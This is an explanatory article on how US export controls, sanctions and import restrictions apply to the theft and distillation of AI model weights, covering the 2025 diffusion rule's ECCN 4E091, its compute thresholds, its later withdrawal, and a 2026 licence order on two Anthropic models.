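# Export controls, sanctions and import limits against the theft and distillation of AI models

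## Model weights, distillation and the trade laws that can reach them

Export controls are laws that require government permission to send certain goods, software and technical knowledge out of a country. The United States has for decades applied them to civilian products with military uses, from machine tools to encryption software, and since October 2022 it has used them to limit China's supply of the most advanced computer chips. From January 2025 it also tried to bring AI models themselves under trade law. Officials feared that a foreign rival might steal a leading American model, or reproduce much of what it can do by collecting its answers and training on them. The US government now accuses Chinese companies of doing the latter on an industrial scale.

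Governments can use trade law against the theft and distillation of AI models through export licences, limits on the use of models and chips over the internet, blacklists of foreign companies, financial sanctions, and bars on foreign products. Most of these tools were created when the concern was stopping physical goods, blueprints or bank transfers. An AI model can be sent across a border as a file, but people abroad can also query it while it stays on a domestic server, and the law treats these two cases very differently.

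### Weights and answers

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a program adjusts billions of these weights, a little at a time, until the model predicts its training text well. Although weights are expensive to produce, copying them costs little, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, train it further or strip out its safeguards.

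In a hypothetical case, a developer in California keeps the weights of its best model in a file on a server and runs the model on other machines to answer requests from customers around the world. A rival company in Shanghai wants the model's abilities.

A model is closed-weight as long as its developer keeps the weights file secret. Customers reach it only through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests from their software to the developer's machines and returns the answers. Leading American labs have traditionally sold their models this way, as Vagle explains in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026). A model is open-weight if the developer posts the file for anyone to download and run. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam,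 2026) builds on this point to argue where controls can still work.

The rival could try to steal the file of model weights by hacking the server or recruiting an employee. If it succeeds, it has an exact copy of the model and never needs to send the developer another request.

Instead of taking the weights file, a rival could use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The rival opens accounts, sends a large number of prompts (coding problems, say) through the API, saves the answers and discards the bad ones. It then trains its own model on the rest, adjusting the weights so that, given each prompt, the model assigns a higher probability to each successive word of the saved answer. Engineers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model being trained the student. A developer that distils its own model can also train the student on the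 probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word, which carry more information than the finished text. An outsider usually has only the text.

The student model gains some of the teacher's skills but has different weights, and often a different size and design. How much it gains is disputed. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that distillation helps Chinese labs start reasoning behaviour in their models but explains less of their progress than many in Washington believe. Fedasiuk attributes the efficiency of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, mainly to a change in reinforcement learning (training by reward), and argues that stopping distillation would slow Chinese labs but not halt them.

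Distillation is also an ordinary technique. Fedasiuk notes that every AI lab uses it, and American labs distil their own models to make smaller ones. The developer in California objects to unauthorised distillation, in which the rival trains on its model's answers against the terms of service, often through false or proxy accounts. The distinction matters for lawmakers because a ban on the technique would affect the whole industry and would be nearly impossible to enforce, since any customer who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data.

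### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian and dual-use items through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An item can be a physical commodity, software, or "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use something.

An exporter must first determine whether an item is "subject to the EAR". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* includes, with a few exclusions, everything in the United States and everything of US origin anywhere in the world. It also includes foreign-made items if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of their value, which is 25% for most destinations. Foreign direct product rules extend the controls to certain other items made abroad with American technology or equipment.

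The weights file in California is therefore subject to the EAR, but that alone does not require the developer to do anything. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736*, anyone may deal in such an item without a licence unless a rule expressly requires one.

Whether a rule applies depends on five facts, which *Part 732* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations lists: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The exporter classifies the item by finding it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and gives the reasons for control. Gravity meters, for instance, fall under ECCN 6A007, and BIS controls them for reasons of national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. The exporter then checks the Country Chart, a table with a row for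 each country and columns for the reasons. An X where the row and column meet means the export needs a licence.

An item that no entry describes is classified as EAR99. It usually needs no licence, but it can need one if the destination is under embargo or if BIS has restricted the recipient or use. BIS created an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, in January 2025. It removed the entry in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

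Even where the chart shows an X, the exporter may not have to apply for a licence. A licence exception, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740*, is a standing authorisation to export, under stated conditions, an item that would otherwise need a licence. Exceptions mostly remove licence requirements that are based on the item and its destination, and seldom remove those based on the recipient.

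These rules apply only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and these terms are broader than in everyday usage. If the developer copies its weights to a data centre in Ireland, that is an export, because the term covers any transmission out of the United States, electronic or physical. Sending the file on from Ireland to Singapore is a reexport. If the Irish data centre gives the file to another Irish company, or puts it to a new use, that is an in-country transfer.

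An export can also take place inside the United States. When someone there releases technology or source code to a foreign person, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats this as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. A conversation or a look at a screen can count as a release. So if one of the developer's engineers is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, showing that engineer controlled source code is an export to China. The same reasoning would cover weights that BIS classed as technology, although the terms of a particular ECCN may exempt such releases.

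Storing unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if the owner protects it with end-to-end encryption that meets a federal standard and does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), such as China. A developer could therefore keep an encrypted copy of its weights in Ireland without exporting them. But giving someone the key, knowing that this will release the contents, requires the same authorisation as giving them the contents.

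### Why published information is exempt

The largest gap in the EAR is a deliberate exclusion for published material. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software falls outside the regulations once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by posting it on a public website.

A licence controls who may receive something, so it has no practical use once everyone already can. Requiring a licence before publication also raises a constitutional concern, because it looks much like censorship. Vagle considers it unsettled whether model weights are speech under the First Amendment, but argues that any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

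While the developer in California keeps its model weights private, they are subject to the EAR, and BIS can require a licence to send them to Shanghai. If the developer posts the weights for anyone to download, the EAR no longer apply, and the rival in Shanghai may take a copy. BIS has made exceptions to this exemption for some published encryption software and for files that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a firearm. It could try to write a similar exception for weights, but would then have to defend it against the constitutional objection.

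### Where trade law can act

A licensing system binds the developer, its customers and the companies that host its files, but it does not stop thieves, because they do not apply for licences.

On paper, the EAR apply to thieves. A person who uses a password, or any other means, to release controlled technology or software to themselves needs the same authorisation as an exporter. General Prohibition Ten also forbids anyone to buy, store, use or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that it was exported in violation of the rules. A cloud company in a third country that knowingly hosted stolen weights could violate that prohibition. But both provisions apply only if the export broke a rule. If weights need no licence for China, taking them is still theft, and very likely a computer crime, but it is hard to see what export rule the thief has broken. Even if the thief has broken one,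 an American penalty would have little effect on a company in Shanghai with no American assets or suppliers.

Distillation is even harder to fit under export controls, because the weights never leave the server. Only text crosses the border, and the rival receives only what any paying customer may receive. Most of that text is not "technology" as the EAR defines it, so it is not subject to the EAR.

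This difficulty is why the US government has not relied on controlling the weights alone. Trade law can also restrict the supply of a service, dealings with a person and access to the market.

Controlling the item means requiring a licence for the weights file, as under ECCN 4E091. This can make a developer careful about where it keeps copies and who receives them, but it does not restrict the model's answers.

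Control of the service means limiting who may use the model, or the chips needed to train and run one. The Commerce Department tried to limit use of the model in June 2026, when it told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide, as Khawam recounts. Egan (2026) called the order "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after eighteen days, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The shutdown exposed the weakness of this kind of control, since a provider that cannot tell a rival from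 its other customers has to shut out both.

Chips are a more tangible target, and the rival needs them both to run stolen weights and to train a student model on collected answers. If it cannot import them, it can rent time on them in another country. To restrict such rentals, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to ship advanced chips to data centres anywhere that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.

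Some measures target the company that stole the weights or distilled the model. BIS can put it on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that may not receive items subject to the EAR without a licence. The government can also impose blocking sanctions, which freeze the company's property under US jurisdiction and forbid Americans to deal with it. Neither measure depends on stopping the weights or the model's answers at the border, but the government must identify who was behind the accounts. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours using both tools with care, and argues that blocking sanctions would reach further than a listing, into payments, hosting and licensing. It also reports a concern that extracted abilities spread from a few Chinese labs to others through open-weight releases, where measures aimed at named companies cannot easily reach them.

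The United States could also make copying less profitable by restricting imports of the rival's models or keeping them out of government purchasing. Fedasiuk describes a Washington divided between people who want Chinese models restricted or banned from American infrastructure and software engineers who have come to rely on them. If the rival in Shanghai sells access through its own API, it would lose customers under a ban. But if it has published its weights, American companies may already be running copies on their own machines without paying it, and a ban would mostly hurt those companies.

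## The January 2025 export control on closed model weights

Before January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of the chips used to train advanced AI models, but the Commerce Control List had no entry for the models themselves. In the Biden administration's final week, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. The rule dealt mostly with chips, but it also added an entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most heavily trained closed-weight models.

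The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. BIS then announced that it would not enforce the requirements due to start on 15 May, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The control therefore never operated in practice, and the arguments about it concern its design.

### The ENFORCE Act

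In 2024 it was unclear whether BIS had the power to control AI models. That May, Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill with another Republican and two Democrats to remove the doubt. The committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) warns that BIS lacked "clear legal authority" over AI systems, and that a leading American company could therefore sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a licence.

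The U.S. House of Representatives' *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024) would have amended the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the legal basis for the EAR, to let the president require a licence to export "covered" AI systems, including their weights. The bill also applied to work done by Americans, so BIS could, for example, have required an American lab to carry out security checks before collaborating with a lab linked to the Chinese military.

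Until the Commerce Department wrote a permanent definition, the bill's definition of a covered system would have included any system whose capabilities posed a serious risk to national security, for instance by making it much easier to build a biological or nuclear weapon, or by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. Adding safeguards would not have taken a system outside the definition. McCaul told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the bill would not affect open-source models, although the version he introduced contained no exemption for them.

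The software trade association SIIA objected to the bill in a letter to the committee, *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024). It argued that licensing would delay American releases and help foreign firms, that models change too often for licences to keep up, and that there was no agreed way to measure the risks. Supporters replied that the bill only settled what BIS was allowed to do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China* stresses that the bill itself imposed no new controls.

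The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3, according to its *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024), but the bill did not become law. BIS still issued the diffusion rule, basing it on the 2018 act as it stood, which lets BIS regulate exports of items under US jurisdiction. It listed model weights as a kind of computer technology.

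### What ECCN 4E091 covered

Unlike the bill, the rule defined controlled models by how much computation their training used. The entry covered the weights, or "parameters", of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. The count included the main training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not data collection and preparation.

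The Bureau of Industry and Security illustrated the count with one layer of a model that connects *I* inputs to *O* outputs, and so has *N* = *I* × *O* weights. Passing one item of data forward through the layer takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or 2*N* operations. Working backward to calculate how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many, or 4*N*. Each item of training data therefore requires 6*N* operations, and a dataset of *D* items requires 6*ND*.

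In a language model the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the usual estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a dense model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is about 38% of the threshold, which a model of this size would reach at about 41 trillion tokens. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so ECCN 4E091 would have covered the model.

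The entry did not apply to published weights, in line with the general exemption for published technology. An American developer could therefore have posted a model of any size online, but would have needed a licence to send the same file privately to a company in Brazil.

BIS also excluded closed models that were no better than what anyone could already download, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a stronger one were free. Under the entry's second note, the threshold would rise as the best open-weight model improved. An exporter had to estimate how many operations it would take, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model that matched the best open one on widely used benchmarks. If the estimate was 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations no longer needed a licence. The exporter could rely on guidance from BIS or a technical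 opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a ruling.

This exclusion did not quite do what BIS intended. When it explained the rule, BIS described the excluded models as "less powerful" than the best open one, but the note compared models by the number of operations used to train them, which is only a rough guide to power. BIS believed that developers of closed models had private techniques for getting more capability from the same computation. Once the threshold had risen, a developer with such techniques could have trained a closed model that was below the threshold but stronger than any open model.

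### Further training and borrowed answers

Companies often take an open-weight model, train it further and keep the result private. The entry controlled such a model only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. The percentage set the threshold only once that number passed 10^26. (BIS's explanation gives the fixed threshold as 2 × 10^25, but the entry's figure is the binding one.)

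At first this allowance would have made little difference. Someone who started from an open model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations would have had to add 6.2 × 10^25 to reach the threshold, far more than the allowance. The allowance would have mattered only for open models above 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

The provision that comes closest to distillation dealt with models trained on the output of other models. It applied if more than 10% of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model. The developer then had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the weights of the model that produced the data were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train that model.

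Suppose a company trains a student with 100 billion parameters on five trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^24 operations. One trillion of those tokens are private answers from the closed one-trillion-parameter model above. Generating them, at two operations per parameter for each token, took about 2 × 10^24 operations, and training the teacher took 1.2 × 10^26. Adding these three figures gives the student a total of 1.25 × 10^26, which is over the threshold even though its own training took only a fortieth as many operations as the teacher's.

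This provision would have stopped an American lab from distilling its best model into a small one and exporting the copy freely. It could also have covered a closed model that a Chinese company trained on an American model's answers. But it only classified the finished model and did not restrict collecting the answers, and the company could have removed its model from the entry by publishing the weights.

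### Licences and the terms for allies

For models above the threshold, the rule required a licence to export, reexport or transfer the weights to or within any country. BIS would have reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would expect to refuse them.

The terms were much easier for companies from 18 places besides the United States: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. Legal summaries differ on what those terms were. According to a summary on LexBlog, the presumption of denial covered every application for weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes a licence exception for companies from allied countries. BIS's explanation of the rule mentions both the exception and a presumption of approval.

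AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) is an archived copy of the regulations. Under them, allied companies did not need to apply for a licence if they met the conditions of an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. The presumption of denial applied only to recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was outside the listed countries. The regulations contain a presumption of approval for allies who apply to import chips, but none for weights. A presumption of approval for weights appears only in BIS's explanation, and it would have mattered only to an allied company that could not use the exception.

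Eligibility for the exception depended on where a company had its headquarters. A French company's office in Singapore could have received controlled weights under the exception, but a Singaporean company's office in Paris could not. The exception did not cover any recipient located in Macau or a D:5 country, whatever its nationality.

### Security abroad and foreign employees

An allied company could use the exception only if it stored the weights in a facility that met three sets of security guidelines, which were due to apply from January 2026. The data centre had to meet the US government's strictest standard for commercial cloud services, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Its server rooms could not have windows. It needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes.

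Other guidelines were specific to AI. The company had to keep the weights on machines that held no other organisation's data. It also had to cap each connection to the weights at the data rate needed for its legitimate purpose. If someone could copy the weights out within six months at that rate, the connection had to run through a narrow, well-defined API. A one-trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter is two terabytes, so this requirement would have applied to any connection allowed to send more than about 127 kilobytes a second.

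The company also had to vet its staff and could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country. It had to run additional checks on people who had worked for companies based in those places.

These conditions applied only to copies stored abroad under the exception. A California developer that kept its weights in the United States had no new security duties, even though the weights could be stolen there too.

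BIS also largely exempted deemed exports. Permanent regular employees of American and allied companies could work with controlled weights without a licence, whatever their nationality. A Chinese engineer on the California developer's staff could have kept working on its best model, but a visiting researcher from another organisation could still have needed a licence.

### Models trained on American chips or in American data centres

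BIS also used a foreign direct product rule to cover weights that had never been in the United States. Most advanced AI chips are subject to the EAR because their makers use American technology, even if the factory is in Taiwan. The new rule treated a data centre built with such chips as a plant, and the weights of a model trained there as the plant's product. If the model passed the 10^26 threshold, its weights were also subject to the EAR, wherever the developer was. Fine-tuning or compressing the model afterwards on other chips did not change this.

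On paper, that gave the United States authority over Chinese companies inside China. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett (2025) pointed out that a Chinese company that had trained a model on chips subject to US export controls would need a BIS licence to transfer it to another Chinese company within China. BIS had no obvious way to detect such a transfer. A French developer that trained a large closed model on American-designed chips would also have been subject to the rule, and would have been much more likely to comply.

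An American cloud company that trains a model for a foreign company's American subsidiary can hand over the weights without exporting them, but the subsidiary can then send them to its parent. BIS therefore added a "red flag", a warning sign that a company must look into before it goes ahead with a deal. The red flag applied to any provider that helped train a model above the threshold for a customer with headquarters or an ultimate parent outside the listed allied countries. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, it had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. A provider that ignored the warning risked liability for aiding a violation.

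### What the rule left alone

The rule's largest omission was deliberate: the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed no new restrictions on using models through applications and APIs. It wanted people around the world to benefit from advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places. A customer in Shanghai could still send as many prompts as the developer would accept.

The rule did little to prevent distillation. The security guidelines required hosts abroad to log API use and protect their APIs against model extraction, but they were mainly meant to prevent the theft of weights through the API, and they did not limit who could buy access.

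### The case for the control

BIS argued that the most advanced models could help people with little expertise build chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks, and improve foreign militaries and surveillance systems. A developer that sells access through an API can add safeguards and refuse dangerous requests, but someone who holds the weights can remove those safeguards. BIS particularly emphasized that a terrorist group that obtained a set of weights even once could keep the model's full abilities permanently, and that the file could spread anywhere.

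The control was also meant to complement the limits on chips, which alone do not stop a rival from stealing a trained model. Training a model above the threshold takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, so a country that cannot get the chips has a strong reason to take finished weights instead. SIIA had pointed out in 2024 that a national commission on AI recommended controlling hardware rather than models. Supporters of the diffusion rule also tended to emphasise chips. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) called keeping America's lead in computing power essential, and the think tank IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* described control of computing power as the most promising way to steer the spread of AI.

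A licence requirement would have made taking controlled weights to China an export violation as well as a theft. It would not have physically stopped a thief, but American penalties could then have reached a cloud company abroad that knowingly hosted the stolen copy. Such a company may have much more to lose in the United States than the thief does.

### Objections and replies

One objection was that the computation used to train a model is a poor measure of its danger, which depends on what the model can do. Taken literally, the entry would have treated a closed weather-forecasting model above the threshold the same as one that could help design a pathogen. BIS replied that more computation generally improves performance for a given design, and that it would consider better measures as they appeared. A computation threshold is also practical, because developers budget computation before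 training and can tell early whether the rule will apply. The ENFORCE Act's definition was based directly on dangerous abilities, but applying it would have required testing for them without agreed standards.

LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* defends such thresholds as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny, as long as regulators can update them. ECCN 4E091 only partly fit that description, because crossing the threshold directly triggered a presumption of denial for recipients outside the allied list, and BIS planned to examine the recipient and its security more closely than the model.

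A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve, a risk that LawAI raised in comments on AI policy in California. If developers learn to train twice as efficiently, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations can match one that previously took 10^26, but its weights need no licence. The rule let the threshold rise as open models improved, but BIS would have had to amend the rule to lower the threshold. MIRI, a research institute concerned with catastrophic AI risks, generally supported the framework in its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) and urged BIS to consider algorithmic progress and computing work other than the main training run. The entry counted training after the main run, but not the computation a finished model uses to answer questions, which can also improve its performance.

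Estimates differ on how far the threshold was above existing models. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* places GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus at around 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the threshold at roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time. Either way, BIS was targeting the next generation of models. It considered controls on earlier closed models pointless because developers already stored those models' weights around the world and foreign companies offered similar models.

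The essay's main complaint is that the exemptions made the control largely symbolic, because every model with published weights fell outside it. BIS had anticipated this objection. In January 2025 it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of publishing weights were greater than the risks for now. Small companies could build products such as translation tools on open models, and independent researchers could study the models' safety.

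The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, soon challenged that judgment. Its comment on the rule cited the "DeepSeek moment" as evidence that America's lead was far from assured, and argued that American companies needed their models to be used worldwide because that use gives them data for research. Calling the control "symbolic" seems too strong for early 2025, when BIS believed that closed models had a real lead. But the control could protect only that lead, and a Chinese developer could shrink it at any time by publishing a better model.

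Critics also warned that the rule would harm America's partners. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* argues that the rule would significantly damage the country's global position, although the paper deals mainly with the limits on chips. BIS could defend the control on weights by citing the licence exception and unrestricted API access. But the list of allies was short and left out Poland, Portugal, Israel, India, Singapore and Switzerland, so companies based there would have faced a presumption of denial.

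The control on weights would have affected few of those companies, because developers seldom give anyone a copy of a leading closed model. An American cloud company could still have hosted the weights in Warsaw under the exception and sold access to Polish customers. Foreign developers had more reason to complain. The foreign direct product rule would have made a French or Japanese company follow American licensing rules for a model it had designed and trained at home, even though some allied governments were writing their own controls.

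## How the weight control was withdrawn and what rules still apply to weights

The Commerce Department withdrew the control on model weights in two steps, eighteen months apart. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It did not remove the text, including ECCN 4E091, the entry for weights, until 19 November 2026. Writers often treat the two steps as one. For example, the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (June 2026) treats the rule as rescinded in May 2025, although the entry for weights was still in the regulations when the essay appeared.

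### The announcement of May 2025

BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised a regulation to formalise the rescission and, later, a replacement. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the bureau gave no timetable for the replacement and did not describe its content.

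The announcement did not mention model weights. Its complaint about second-tier countries mainly concerned chips, because the rule capped how many advanced chips most countries could import.

Protests before the withdrawal had the same focus. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* reports opposition from industry, members of Congress and allied countries that would have needed licences. The law firm adds that after BIS dropped the rule, chip controls went back to where they stood in December 2024, when American companies could sell to many countries but faced strict controls on sales to China.

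Fewer commentators addressed the weight control, and their views differed from the complaints about quotas. SIIA had opposed any licensing of models, while *The Open Weight Paradox* criticised the control for exempting too much. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* says supporters of tighter controls fear that weights could leak and that adversaries could fine-tune American models for malicious ends. It also warns that the United States could drive away the allies it needs if it acts alone.

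The May announcement gave no separate reason for abandoning the weight control. Someone could accept every complaint about chip quotas and still want a licence requirement for weights, and BIS could have kept one because weights had their own entry on the Commerce Control List. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reports that the agency's regulatory agenda for spring 2025 referred to rescinding only "portions" of the framework.

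### Eighteen months on the books

The instruction not to enforce the rule did not repeal it. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* describes the May 2025 announcement as a formal signal that the department intended to rescind the rule. Until the department did so, the regulations still required a licence to send weights above the threshold to any country. A developer that copied such weights to a Singaporean company in March 2026 without a licence would have broken the rule as written, but would have had good reason to expect no penalty unless Kessler or a successor reversed the instruction.

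The uncertainty caused more trouble for chips, because the diffusion rule had written some older BIS guidance into the regulations. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear whether those parts were still valid. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reported that on 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a licence requirement from 2023 still applied to chips sent to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS had sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review in February, but the diffusion rule stayed in the regulations until November.

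The rule that finally removed the weight control deals mostly with rented access to American chips. In that rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security presented the removal as formalising the May 2025 announcement and said it had never enforced the diffusion rule. The Bureau kept some provisions on chips but did not replace ECCN 4E091, the control on weights.

The change also affects foreign developers. The foreign direct product rule for weights applied only to models that met the terms of the entry, so it now covers none. If a French company trains a large closed model in France on American-designed chips, using those chips no longer makes the weights subject to the EAR.

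### What a developer has to check today

Closed weights held in the United States remain subject to the EAR. BIS treated weights as technology when it created ECCN 4E091, and the Harvard Law Review essay also says that giving someone direct access to weights probably releases technology.

The classification of weights as technology is open to dispute. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some item, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department has not identified which controlled items a general-purpose model is required for. If weights were instead a kind of object code, the machine-readable form of a program, showing them to a foreign employee in the United States would not be a deemed export, because the EAR exclude object code from that rule.

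The distinction now matters little for most purposes. No entry describes the weights of a general-purpose model, so they are EAR99 by default, and a developer can send them to most countries, including China, without a licence. China is in Country Group D:5 because of an arms embargo, which does not by itself restrict EAR99 items. A model built for a controlled purpose, such as designing missile parts, might still fall under an existing entry.

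The remaining rules depend on who will receive the weights and what they will do with them. CSET's *Don’t Forget the Catch-All Basics of AI Export Controls* says that for more than 30 years the EAR have barred anyone from exporting any American technology, software or commodity that they know will support work on missiles or on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Another provision requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that it is meant for military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Knowing includes being aware that this is highly probable.

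These provisions leave a good deal out, because military intelligence is narrower than military use in general, and a buyer that looks like an ordinary software company and gives no cause for suspicion triggers neither. BIS can cover such cases by notifying an exporter in writing that a particular transaction carries an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence. The exporter then needs a licence, regardless of what it knew before.

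CSET explains that American citizens and companies also may not support the development, production or use of these weapons, even if none of the items involved is subject to the EAR. The restriction can therefore apply to work with open-weight models. An American engineer who fine-tuned a downloaded model for a Chinese nuclear weapons laboratory could violate it, even though the laboratory was free to download the same model itself.

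### The policy statement on training models

BIS published a policy statement on AI training the day it announced the rescission. The statement covers models intended for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence and trained for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists activities that may require a licence if the person involved knows of that purpose. One is sending advanced chips to whoever will do the training, and Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) makes clear that this includes foreign cloud providers. A company that already has the chips abroad may also need a licence to transfer them to a new user, or put them to a new use, for such training. Americans may need one to support the training through a contract, a service or a job.

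BIS also warned that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training such models even if the company had not broken any rules.

The statement was guidance on existing end-use rules and created no new control on weights. It did not cover a Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia to train a commercial chatbot. But the part about support could apply to an American developer that supplied weights to the Malaysian data centre, knowing that a Chinese military intelligence agency had ordered the further training.

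Read broadly, it could even apply to distillation, if a developer sold a model's answers knowing that the buyer would use them to train such a model. The developer is unlikely to know this if the buyer opens accounts under false names.

### Sending the same file to three recipients

Suppose the developer in California wants to copy the weights of its best closed model, trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, to its subsidiary in Ireland. Under ECCN 4E091, the developer would have needed either a licence or the exception for allied companies. Now it needs neither, unless it knows of a prohibited use or user. The security conditions attached to the exception no longer apply either. The file is still subject to the EAR in Ireland, so the subsidiary must make the same checks before it sends the weights on to anyone else.

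The developer could also send the file to a subsidiary in Shanghai, which would have required a licence under the diffusion rule. Today the weights are EAR99 whether they go to Shanghai or Dublin, and the developer needs no licence on the basis of the item or the destination. But it must consider who will use the copy, and it would need a licence if the subsidiary's main customer were a military intelligence agency. If the subsidiary later gave the file to another Chinese company, that would be an in-country transfer and would require a new check.

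The developer can avoid exporting the weights by keeping them in California and letting the staff in Shanghai use the model remotely. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes how BIS has long treated software. Sending code abroad, or making it available for download there, is an export. Letting foreigners use a program on an American server has not counted as an export, provided that they cannot download it and do not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

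The published export rules no longer stop an American lab from storing its most valuable model weights in a Shanghai office, as long as it knows of no link to weapons or military intelligence. The lab's main reason not to do so is the commercial risk of losing them.

A developer selling to a Chinese company on the Entity List needs a licence for whatever the company's entry covers, which is usually every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 weights. The requirement would still apply if the company opened an office in Singapore.

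The rules on selling to an unlisted affiliate are less clear. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions on listed companies to some of their affiliates, but a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. Unless BIS has prolonged the suspension, the developer must again check who owns its customer.

### The June 2026 order

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without publishing a rule. Such a letter made Anthropic switch off Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. This is the only known case in which the government has required licences for frontier models by name.

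Mayer Brown cites public reports that an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards. Users could then have used the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

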